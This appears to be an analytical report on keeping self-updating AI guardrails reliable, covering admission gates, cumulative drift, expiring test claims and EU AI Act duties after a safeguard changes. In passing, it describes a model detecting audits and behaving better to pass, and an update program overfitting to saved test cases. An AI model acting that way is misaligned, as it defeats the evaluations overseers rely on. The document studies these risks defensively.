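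The gate rejected an edit instructing the agent to stop treating official designations as a reason to flag anyone. On past cases, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added only four, so it passed the first condition. But it failed the second because it would have reversed 864 of the 6,696 decisions that the current version got right, or 12.9%.

Visible errors do not always mislead. When only the ownership threshold rose, the new rule required fewer flags, and the ungated system did nearly as well as the gated one. A company can't count on that, because it would have to know in advance whether a change called for more flags or fewer. Customers' complaints about refunds have the same bias.

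### Who supplies the right answers

A gate can test an edit only if it has the right answer for each past case, and a policy change makes some of the stored answers wrong. For example, an owner with a 27% stake should be flagged under the old 25% threshold. If the threshold rises to 30%, the agent should clear that owner, but a gate that uses the old labels counts this as a new mistake.

Akhtyamov tested a gate with old labels, and it rejected all 8,490 edits that the program proposed, including 470 instances of the exactly correct repair. A company that updates its policy but not its test data would have the same problem and might conclude that no good edit exists.

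Someone in the compliance department can fix this by writing the new rule as a short program that relabels all the past cases. That person then decides what counts as correct, and the system only searches for a way to achieve it. If the person writes the rule wrongly, the system will follow the mistaken rule, but the rule is short enough for a colleague to check.

This would be harder for a chatbot's guardrail. A program can compare an ownership stake with 30%, but deciding whether a conversation advances gambling takes judgement. Someone would have to relabel thousands of stored conversations or trust another model to do it, and that model's errors would affect the test results.

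The gate can also be too strict. In the most severe runs with chains of companies, the correct repair changed so many decisions that random flips alone could push it over the 0.5% limit, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. With a 1% limit, it recovered in all ten and admitted no harmful edits. Whoever sets the limit therefore makes a policy decision, because a low limit can keep a safeguard from adapting and a high one allows more losses.

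### What the simulation leaves open

The agent followed a fixed rule, apart from the random flips, and the program that proposed edits chose from a set range that always included the right one. Neither was a language model. The experiment therefore shows that a gate can choose well among simple edits, but it did not test whether a language model would propose good ones.

A language model writes free text, and a new sentence in its instructions can have side effects on cases nobody thought to store. Akhtyamov's harness never exceeded 253 characters. The simulation also applied the same random flips to every version, which made them easier to compare. Language models vary from one run to the next, so a gate would be less able to distinguish a real loss from noise.

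The finding of zero harmful admissions is weaker evidence than it seems. Akhtyamov split the past cases into two halves, one for the gate and one for checking its decisions. Akhtyamov acknowledges that both halves came from the same stream and the same rule, so an edit that passed on one would almost always pass on the other. The contrast with the 309 harmful edits is more informative, because both systems faced the same cases and received the same feedback.

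### Small losses that add up

Like Sangfor's deployment rule, Akhtyamov's gate compares each version only with the one before, so small losses can add up. If every update loses the full 0.5% of the cases that its predecessor got right, and later updates recover none of them, the share lost after 20 updates is

$$1 - (1-0.005)^{20} \approx 0.095$$

A safeguard that changed every night could reach 20 updates in three weeks. In the worst case, it would then fail on about 9.5% of the cases it originally handled correctly, even though every update had passed. Akhtyamov's gated system made at most four changes in a run, which limits the loss to about 2%.

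Each update has to fix more errors of some kind than it causes, so overall accuracy can rise while old protections disappear. A decline of this kind did not show in SafeCoEvo's combined score. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that agents can lose some of their safety training as they accumulate memories of their own past tasks.

Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure rule measures change from the original system, and an admission gate can do the same. The company saves the set of cases that the released version got right, $C_0$, and sets a limit on the total loss, such as 2%. If $h_i$ is the version after update $i$ and $y(x)$ is the right answer for case $x$, the additional condition is

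$$\frac{\bigl|\{x \in C_0 : h_i(x) \neq y(x)\}\bigr|}{|C_0|} \leq 0.02$$

Four updates that each lost 0.5% would fit within this limit, and a fifth would not. A named person would then have to decide whether to reject the update, repair it, or accept the accumulated loss and start again from a new baseline. The test also takes little work, because the company only has to run the new version on saved cases.

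Some departures from the original are intentional. When the policy changes, the company has to remove the test cases whose right answer has changed, or the limit will block the new policy. It could remove inconvenient cases at the same time, so it should record who removed each case and why.

The saved cases also reflect the threats that existed at release. A guardrail could still pass them all after losing a protection added in a later update, so each new protection needs its own saved cases and its own limit. If the program that writes the updates sees the same cases every time, it may learn to pass them without handling similar ones correctly. The company can reduce this risk by hiding some of the cases from that program.

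### When the model changes underneath

When a company builds its assistant on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, the assistant may behave differently even though the company has changed nothing. Akhtyamov lists this among the failures the gate cannot prevent. The log can prove that the harness is the same as last week, but not that the model is.

Changes in behavior between model versions were large in the early years of chatbots. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share answered directly fell from 21% to 5% (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). If a company had tuned its own filter to the March version, the old test results no longer described the product.

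Akhtyamov recommends fixing the model version and its settings where the developer allows it, recording what each tool returned, and regularly sending the model a fixed set of "canary" prompts. A small set can be enough to notice a change. If an update alters the results for 2% of such prompts, a set of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one affected prompt. A model's answers also vary without an update, so the company first needs to measure the normal variation. A change beyond that is a reason to pay for the larger test, though it doesn't show that the model has become less safe.

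### Test results with an expiry date

A test report normally has a date but no expiry, so people can keep citing it long after the system has changed. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes to replace the usual pass mark with a narrower claim that lapses by itself. The claim has these parts:

- the exact configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools and memory
- the mix of situations in which the company expects to use it
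- the highest acceptable failure rate
- the accepted chance of passing a system that exceeds this rate
- the number of tasks after which the claim expires
- a fallback, such as human staff, for when the claim no longer holds

In the main example, the limit is a 5% failure rate and the accepted chance of a wrong pass is 2.5%. An auditor checks 400 tasks, and the system passes if it fails on no more than 11. That is 2.75% of the sample, which is below the 5% limit because a system that exceeds the limit could still do well on the sample by luck. The company then monitors the system in use. The fallback takes over if the monitor raises an alarm, the configuration changes, or the claim expires, and it stays in place until the system passes again.

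Under this scheme, nobody could use a test from March to defend a filter setting from June. The scheme suits safeguards that people update every month or two, but it suits LiSA poorly because every new rule would void the claim. A fresh audit each day would require people to check 146,000 tasks a year. The company could release its changes in batches, but it would lose much of the speed that makes a self-updating safeguard attractive. The EU AI Act instead lets a provider plan some changes in advance.

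Repeated audits also give a bad system more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences in which a system came back for testing 24 times. About 30% of the time, its failure rate was exactly at the 5% limit, which counted as unacceptable, and otherwise it was 2%. The simulations included no language models.

| How the auditor sets the standard at each return | Sequences with at least one wrong pass | Acceptable systems that passed |
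|---|---|---|
| The same standard every time | 23% | 94% |
| Half the previous chance of a wrong pass each time | 1% | 21% |
| An error allowance that grows with each pass and shrinks with each failure | 34% | 92% |

Halving the allowance protects the public best, but after about 15 returns almost no system can pass, however good. The growing and shrinking allowance often lets through at least one bad version, but it keeps bad versions to about 3% of all passes. A regulator would have to decide whether it is more important to avoid ever approving a bad version or to keep the share of bad approvals low. The choice matters less when bad systems are clearly bad, since all three methods almost never passed a bad system when the failure rate of bad systems was 8%.

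Companies and models can also distort the result. A company that chooses its own mix of situations has an incentive to declare the easy ones, so deVadoss would fine it according to how far the declared mix differs from actual use. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better. In one calculation, a system with a 6% failure rate detected every test and failed 60% less often during the audit, which it passed 74% of the time. When the auditor secretly picked tasks from ordinary use and judged them afterwards, the system passed 0.2% of the time.

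An average can also hide poor performance for one group of users. Suppose 1% of a ride-hailing company's customers write in a language its guardrail handles poorly, and the guardrail fails 15% of the time for them and 2% of the time for everyone else. deVadoss calculates that the system would pass the 400-task audit 85% of the time. To give those customers their own guarantee from a random sample, the company would have to check about 31,200 tasks. If it can't check that many, it should say plainly that its result is only an average.

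## When a changed safeguard needs a new EU conformity assessment

Test results under deVadoss's scheme lapse after a set number of tasks, whereas an EU conformity assessment usually holds until the system undergoes a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, the modified system then counts as new and needs a fresh assessment. A company that changes a safeguard therefore has to work out whether the change is substantial.

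Article 3(23) defines "substantial modification", and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. The change must come after the system is on the market or in service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the first assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or change the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

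### Which systems the test covers

A changed safeguard can require a new conformity assessment only if the AI system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

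The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. A ride-hailing company's refund assistant does not fall into any of the high-risk areas, so the company can rewrite the assistant's rules every day without a conformity assessment.

A provider can also decide that a tool in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a person's decision. The provider must document its reasons, and a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can overrule the decision. The exemption may depend on a safeguard. For example, a CV tool might avoid high-risk status because its system prompt restricts it to copying dates and job titles into a form. If someone deletes that restriction and the tool starts ranking applicants, the exemption no longer applies and the tool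 needs its first conformity assessment.

### What the provider foresaw

Whether a change counts as foreseen depends on what the provider wrote in the first assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), points out that the breadth of this assessment is a strategic choice for the provider. A broad assessment takes more work but allows for later changes, while a narrow one shifts the work to whoever changes the system.

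Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Under point 2(f) of Annex IV, the provider must describe the changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

For a self-updating guardrail, the description would have to cover which rules or weights can change, what the guardrail learns from, which tests each update must pass, and how much the results may change. An admission gate is one way to enforce such limits. A statement like "the guardrail will improve over time" should not be enough, because it neither describes a specific change nor explains how the system would stay compliant. US medical device makers can plan changes in a similar way, but the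 US regulator authorises the plan.

Schnurr notes that the exception covers only changes within the limits of the provider's risk assessment, because changes beyond them could bring new risks. The exception also seems to cover only automatic learning, since recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to systems that automatically adapt how they work. LiSA, which writes new rules from user reports each night, appears to fit that description even though its weights stay the same. An employee's edit to a system prompt does not fit it, so the provider would have to rely on the general definition and show that it had planned for such edits.

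Under Article 15, providers of learning systems must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. A hiring guardrail that learns from recruiters' corrections could also pick up their prejudices, so the provider's plan should include a check for this.

### What counts as an effect

Changing a safeguard rarely changes what a system is for, so most disputes will probably be about compliance with the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Schnurr lists four layers at which a change can alter a system's risks: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation that runs the system. Schnurr's examples of safeguard changes are new filter settings, a replacement guardrail and a different safety threshold. A company therefore can't treat a change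 as routine just because it didn't alter the model.

The definition does not specify the size or direction of the effect. A stricter guardrail that stops more bad outputs but delays more applicants also affects accuracy. Schnurr proposes that official guidance focus on new functions that create new or greater risks, and on significant changes in performance or in qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. This would exclude small shifts, but someone would still have to decide which changes are significant. Schnurr would add numerical thresholds where feasible.

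Some safeguard changes may also alter a system's intended purpose, which includes the "context and conditions of use" in the provider's instructions. If the instructions require a person to review every rejection and an employer turns off that review, the employer has arguably changed the intended purpose.

### Who applies the test

The vendor of a hiring tool applies the test itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor, called a notified body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Other Annex III vendors check their own quality management and documentation, then sign a declaration. For medical devices and similar products, the check is part of the assessment the product already needs.

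Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body that issued its certificate before making any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. It must also report any such change it discovers afterward, as it might with a self-updating safeguard. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products.

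A self-assessment has no expiry date, and nobody outside the vendor has to approve its view that a change is routine. If that view is wrong, an authority may find out only after a complaint or an inspection. Reassessment can take less work than the first assessment. Schnurr explains that, according to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

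### A hiring tool and four changes

One of Schnurr's examples is a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs. Suppose it also has a guardrail that reads the tool's written reason for each ranking before a recruiter sees it. If the reason seems to rely unlawfully on a factor such as pregnancy or disability, the guardrail holds the application for a person to check. The vendor assessed the tool and guardrail together.

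The vendor then replaces the guardrail with another company's model. If the first assessment allowed for a replacement and set the tests it must pass, the vendor foresaw the change. Otherwise, the vendor has to compare the two guardrails, including how often each misses an unlawful reason and whether either holds some groups' applications more often. A clear difference probably makes the change substantial. If the results match and the vendor ran enough tests to detect rare failures, it can argue that the change doesn't affect compliance. Schnurr considers a similar case, in which replacing the tool's underlying model significantly changes its accuracy, and concludes that the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

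In the second case, an employer finds too many applications on hold, so it lowers the guardrail's sensitivity in the vendor's settings menu. The code hasn't changed, but more unlawful reasons get through. Schnurr describes an HR department that uses such a menu to adjust scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, and leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The vendor clearly expected customers to use the menu, but it may have tested only the default setting. It makes more sense to treat a setting as foreseen only if the vendor assessed its effects. The vendor could avoid this problem by limiting the menu to the range it tested. An employer that goes outside that range may take on the provider's duties.

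In the other two cases, the guardrail learns from recruiters' decisions about the applications on hold. The vendor described this process in its technical documentation and set a limit for each of three measures.

| Measure (invented figures) | First assessment | Limit | After 3 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful reasons that the guardrail misses | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
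| Applications wrongly put on hold | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Difference in wrongful holds between applicants with and without a career break | 1.0 point | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |

After three months, every measure is within its limit. The vendor needs no new assessment, even though no person approved the individual changes.

After nine months, the guardrail catches more unlawful reasons than before, but it has also learned to hold applications that mention a career break. Many of these come from women who took time off to raise children. Because of this new behavior, the exception no longer covers the change.

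Exceeding a limit does not automatically make the modification substantial, because the change must also affect the tool's compliance or purpose. But the vendor chose the limits to show that the tool would stay compliant, so it would struggle to argue that exceeding one made no difference. To keep the new version, it should assess the tool again. It could instead restore the three-month version, which seems consistent with the aim of the rules, though the Act doesn't address this directly. Restoring it would not help applicants who had already missed out on a job because of the delay.

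A provider may need a new assessment before it tests a new guardrail on real applicants. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 permits such tests with a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr notes that an A/B test within an existing service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a substantial change needs a new assessment before the trial begins. A hiring vendor that copied Uber's limited rollout would face this uncertainty, even though limited rollouts are among the best ways to catch a bad change.

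### When another company's update weakens a safeguard

Schnurr also describes a hospital that links AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients to limit false alarms.

The first vendor then recalibrates its system on a larger, more recent group of patients, under a plan declared in advance. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may set its thresholds badly even though its own vendor has changed nothing. Patients may have a weaker safeguard, and under the definition it is hard to say who, if anyone, must reassess it.

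### The dates, and systems already on sale

None of these duties applies yet. In 2026, the European Union postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one officially recognised under the Act, is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. Vendors therefore have little official guidance on whether a new guardrail affects compliance with, for example, the accuracy requirement.

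Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until it undergoes "significant changes" in its design. The exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. If a vendor lawfully supplies one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep supplying the same design afterwards without an assessment. If the design changes significantly after that date, all the requirements apply. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

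Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This equivalence is hard to apply to a system that has never had a conformity assessment, because there may be no record of what the vendor foresaw. Suppose a hiring tool with a self-updating guardrail goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps learning. Two readings seem plausible. The vendor could argue that the design is the learning process, which has not changed. An authority could reply that the vendor never set limits on that process, so a large enough change in the guardrail's behaviour should count as a significant change.

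The exemption also gives vendors a reason to keep old safeguards, because replacing a weak guardrail in 2028 could bring the whole tool under the Act. Small repairs should not end the exemption, since only a significant change does, but a cautious vendor may put off a larger improvement.

### The missing guidelines

The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the required guidelines on substantial modification among its planned documents. In December 2025, the Commission announced that it would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the guidelines on substantial modification, even in draft.

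The Commission has also been slow to produce other documents. It missed a February deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk and released a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In November, it was still inviting comments on another document for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

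Schnurr recommends that the Commission build on existing EU product rules. Under the *Blue Guide*, a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Software updates count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. A guardrail that became stricter without creating a new harm would be less likely to need a new conformity assessment under this test than under a literal reading of "affected" in the AI Act.

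The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. In draft guidance that Schnurr describes, the Commission compared updates with the original risk assessment, considering whether they open new routes for attack, enable new attack scenarios, or change the likelihood or impact of known risks. The final guidance is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples on various subjects, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

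This method would suit guardrails fairly well. A vendor could list the harms that the old guardrail prevented and check whether the new one makes any of them more likely. But security guidance offers little help with trade-offs, such as when an update reduces unlawful rankings but makes some applicants wait longer. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools, so vendors subject to both may have to assess the same update twice.

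### Routine updates and accumulated changes

Schnurr warns that too broad a definition could stop companies from improving their systems for fear of triggering new duties, and argues that routine updates should normally fall outside it. The argument is especially strong for safeguards, since Sangfor would probably retrain less often if it had to redo a conformity assessment after every round. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes Schnurr's paper, and they would benefit from a lenient rule. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's content.

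If the rule for each update is lenient, a series of small updates could remove a protection. Schnurr therefore suggests that the Commission consider periodically reviewing whether updates that were each too small to count as a substantial modification have together become one. Schnurr adds that the Commission should weigh the value of such reviews against the extra work for companies.

Schnurr does not specify a baseline or a schedule for the review. The obvious baseline is the version the provider first assessed, as in Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure rule. A yearly review would take relatively little work, but a guardrail that went wrong soon after one review could stay in use for almost a year. A limit on total change would catch the problem sooner but would require constant measurement. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale anyway, and the Commission must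 publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could include a check for accumulated change in that template.

A more basic objection is that a one-time assessment does not suit a system that keeps changing. With a learning guardrail, the provider assesses one version and a plan for changing it, and the public then encounters hundreds of versions that nobody has assessed. One reply is that the provider can assess the process that produces those versions, whereas reassessing each one would make frequent updates unaffordable. This is convincing when the plan sets strict, measurable limits, but less so when the same company writes the plan, runs the tests and judges the results, as a vendor of hiring software will. An outside check of the plan would probably do more good than frequent reassessments by the vendor.

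Companies might also change prompts or filters instead of fine-tuning a model, hoping to stay below the threshold. They have no legal reason to do so, because the definition covers any change to the system that affects compliance, and Schnurr's list includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities. But an authority is more likely to notice a newly trained model than a quick edit to a prompt or filter. Annex IV requires providers to describe relevant changes over a system's lifetime, which should help, although the provider first decides which changes are relevant. If companies did favour prompts, people could at least read and reverse the changes.

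### Why chatbots have no baseline

The definition compares a changed system with the one the provider assessed. Providers normally market general-purpose chatbots without a high-risk purpose, and so without a conformity assessment. When OpenAI loosens a filter in ChatGPT, there is no assessed setting to compare it with, although the company may have separate duties as the model's developer.

A chatbot can become part of a high-risk system when someone gives it a high-risk purpose. If a company uses one to build a tool that filters and ranks CVs, that tool needs a conformity assessment, which then provides a baseline. It is harder to classify a general office assistant that HR staff gradually start using to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr cautions that a low threshold could turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems. An AI agent might also take on such work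 as part of a larger task, without anyone deciding to use it for hiring.

Chatbot providers may try to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A provider that presents its system as broadly applicable would be treated as intending high-risk uses unless it consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted those uses. A guardrail that stops the chatbot from ranking job applicants would be better evidence of a real exclusion. If the provider later removed that guardrail, the chatbot might then need a conformity assessment.

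Authorities can now judge a chatbot's safeguards against some harms without a baseline. Since 2 December 2026, a new prohibition has covered AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The European Union gives refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as examples, and considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. The prohibition may not clearly cover a provider that weakens its filter later, because "placing on the market" refers to the first time a system becomes available. However, the safeguards must also correct observed or reported misuse, which suggests that the provider's duty continues after release.

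## Which company, and who inside it, holds the duties after a change

A vendor that sells a hiring tool holds the provider's duties under the EU AI Act, including the conformity assessment. If an employer, a reseller or another firm changes the tool in certain ways, that firm replaces the vendor as the provider and takes on those duties.

### How the provider's duties move

Article 25(1), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The simplest is rebranding. A recruitment agency that puts its own name on the vendor's tool becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else, though the two firms may divide the obligations differently by contract.

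A firm also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. An employer could do this in a few minutes by setting the tool's guardrail far below the range the vendor tested. It would then have to complete a new conformity assessment and produce technical documentation, though it may have no engineers to examine the software.

The remaining way to become a provider is to give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In Schnurr's example, a company that prompts a general chatbot to rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system, even though nobody has altered the chatbot.

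The vendor stops being the provider only "of that specific AI system" and remains the provider for every customer that left the settings alone. Two employers with the same software can therefore have very different duties because one of them changed a threshold.

The supervisor may change as well. Under the final text of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026), the AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If an unrelated firm turns such a system into a hiring tool, that firm becomes the provider, and a national authority would normally supervise it.

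Article 25 is harder to apply to a safeguard that updates itself, because it concerns someone who makes a modification. Suppose a guardrail learns from recruiters' decisions and drifts outside the limits in the vendor's plan. The vendor designed the learning process and could have limited the changes, so the duties most plausibly stay with the vendor. The vendor would have a stronger case for passing them to the employer if the employer had switched on the learning against the instructions.

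An employer that remains a deployer still has duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the relevant authority.

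### What the original provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. The Omnibus made this duty more specific by requiring the original provider, where relevant, to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. If the vendor knows that its guardrail misses more unlawful reasons in Polish than in English, it should tell an employer that takes over its duties.

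The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported that Parliament's negotiators had provisionally agreed on sanctions in March. Like the other rules for high-risk systems, the duty will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

An original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The maker of a general chatbot can use this exemption, but the hiring vendor cannot, because its tool is already high-risk. Schnurr points out that the Act leaves open where the statement must appear and whether the provider needs technical safeguards to back it up. Most chatbot providers have good reason to include the statement, since a sentence in the terms of service is easy to add. A customer that turns the chatbot into a high-risk system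 anyway becomes the provider of that system, with no right to the documentation it needs.

### Where a guardrail vendor fits

If the hiring vendor buys its guardrail from a security company, the vendor remains the provider and must ensure that the whole tool complies. The security company is a supplier under Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the two on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Recital 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, describes such suppliers broadly, as parties whose tools, services or components a provider builds into its system. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the article's list, which removes any doubt that the article covers guardrails that are themselves models.

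Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that such an agreement could have the supplier disclose how well its component performs, what makes it perform worse, how the supplier tested it and which weaknesses the supplier knows about. The supplier can wait for the buyer to ask for some of this, but it has to report an update unprompted, because the buyer may not know that there is anything to ask about. For a component that keeps learning, Schnurr would have the supplier report newly discovered risks and limitations.

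A buyer of a self-updating guardrail should probably ask for more than that, such as notice before each new version, time to test it on the buyer's own saved cases, and the option to stay on the old version. Schnurr would let a buyer ask for more information about components that affect the system's risks more. By that measure, a buyer could justifiably ask detailed questions about a guardrail that is the only barrier against unlawful rankings.

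The supplier can object that the answers would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Schnurr proposes that a trusted third party check the sensitive material and vouch for it. Sending it to a regulator instead would require further guidance, because the supplier's duty is to help the provider.

Companies that use free guardrails have fewer rights against the supplier. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, except general-purpose models. A downloadable classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard does a fairly narrow job, so its developer could argue that it isn't a general-purpose model and that the exemption applies. If it does, a hiring vendor that chose the classifier would have to find its weaknesses by testing.

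Responsibility is less clear when the security company pushes an update that makes the whole tool non-compliant. The more natural reading is that the vendor that hired the company accepted automatic updates and remains responsible for what it sells, although the company is a third party and has arguably made a substantial modification. A contract requiring the vendor to approve each version before it takes effect would avoid the dispute.

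| What happens | Who is the provider afterwards | What the other company owes |
|---|---|---|
| An agency sells the tool under its own name | The agency; a contract may divide the obligations differently | The original vendor must cooperate |
| An employer substantially modifies the tool | The employer | The original vendor must cooperate |
| A company uses a general chatbot to rank applicants | That company | The chatbot's provider must cooperate, unless it ruled out high-risk use |
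| A security company updates the tool's guardrail | Probably still the hiring vendor | The security company must give the help set out in the written agreement |

### Changes that nobody has to report

Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The new provider must register its high-risk system in an EU database, but the original provider would have to think to check it. Until it does, it may keep sending updates tested only on the unmodified version.

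The original provider cannot easily find out for itself how customers use its system. If it offers the system through an API, it may know little about their use of it, even if it has only a few customers. For example, a request to summarise a CV can look the same whether a manager reads the summary or a program uses it to reject the applicant.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot provider that has ruled out high-risk use must still help when someone builds its chatbot into a high-risk system, because Article 25(4) has no equivalent of the waiver. In the companion paper, Schnurr proposes that a supplier's duties should arise only from a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers should be able to exclude such use. A supplier that advertised its product to recruiters could not rely on the exclusion.

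In a chain of suppliers, Schnurr would have each one pass information to its own customer. This is more practical than asking the hiring vendor to sign agreements with companies it has never heard of. But if one supplier decides a change is too minor to mention, nobody further down the chain learns of it.

### The hospital with four AI systems

A safeguard can weaken even when no company has broken a rule. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor recalibrates the scores from its risk estimator (System A), which upsets the alarm thresholds of another vendor's ward monitor (System C). These are two of four high-risk systems that the hospital connected through its own information system. System B suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, and its suggestions are more cautious for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System D uses C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate to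 help allocate beds and plan discharges.

Suppose that A classifies patients as high-risk when their estimated chance of death is 5% or more, and that recalibration lowers its estimate for an 80-year-old patient from 6% to 4%. The new estimate is more accurate, but C's vendor chose the looser alarm threshold for patients the old version classified as low-risk, few of whom were like this one. C may now sound the alarm later for this patient, and D may suggest sending the patient home sooner.

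None of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification, so Article 25(1) does not shift anyone's duties to another company. Article 25(4) might require A's vendor to help C's, since C uses A's output. But the hospital connected the two systems, and their vendors may have no contract with each other. Schnurr's proposal to limit these duties to direct contracts would protect suppliers from duties they could not foresee, but if the Commission adopted it, A's vendor would have no duty to help C's unless the two had a contract.

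The hospital is in the best position to close this gap, because it deals with all four vendors. It could require the vendors to notify it of every recalibration, and run old patient records through the whole chain before accepting the change. Article 26 doesn't clearly require this, because a deployer monitors each system according to the instructions that come with it, and each vendor writes instructions for its own product.

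### The one-third test for general-purpose models

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model faces a different test. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, the company becomes a provider of the model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is computing power. If $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the number of computing operations used to train the original model, and $C_{\text{mod}}$ the number used to modify it, the company is likely to count as a provider when

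$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

A company that modifies a model often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original ($C_{\text{orig}}$). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the company can then use a limit of a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model had systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. A company over the limit has to document only its own modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the heavier duties for such models also apply. The Commission describes its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* as non-binding, though they will guide enforcement.

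Retraining a guardrail comes nowhere near the limit. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token of training text. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the size of Sangfor's guardrail, and 25,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, that gives

$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{7}) \approx 2.6 \times 10^{17}$$

The lower of the two fallback limits is about 130,000 times the compute used in one night's retraining. Even if the Commission added up a year of nightly retraining, the total would be only about 0.3% of that limit. It is uncertain whether the Commission would add it up, because the guidelines do not cover gradual changes, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

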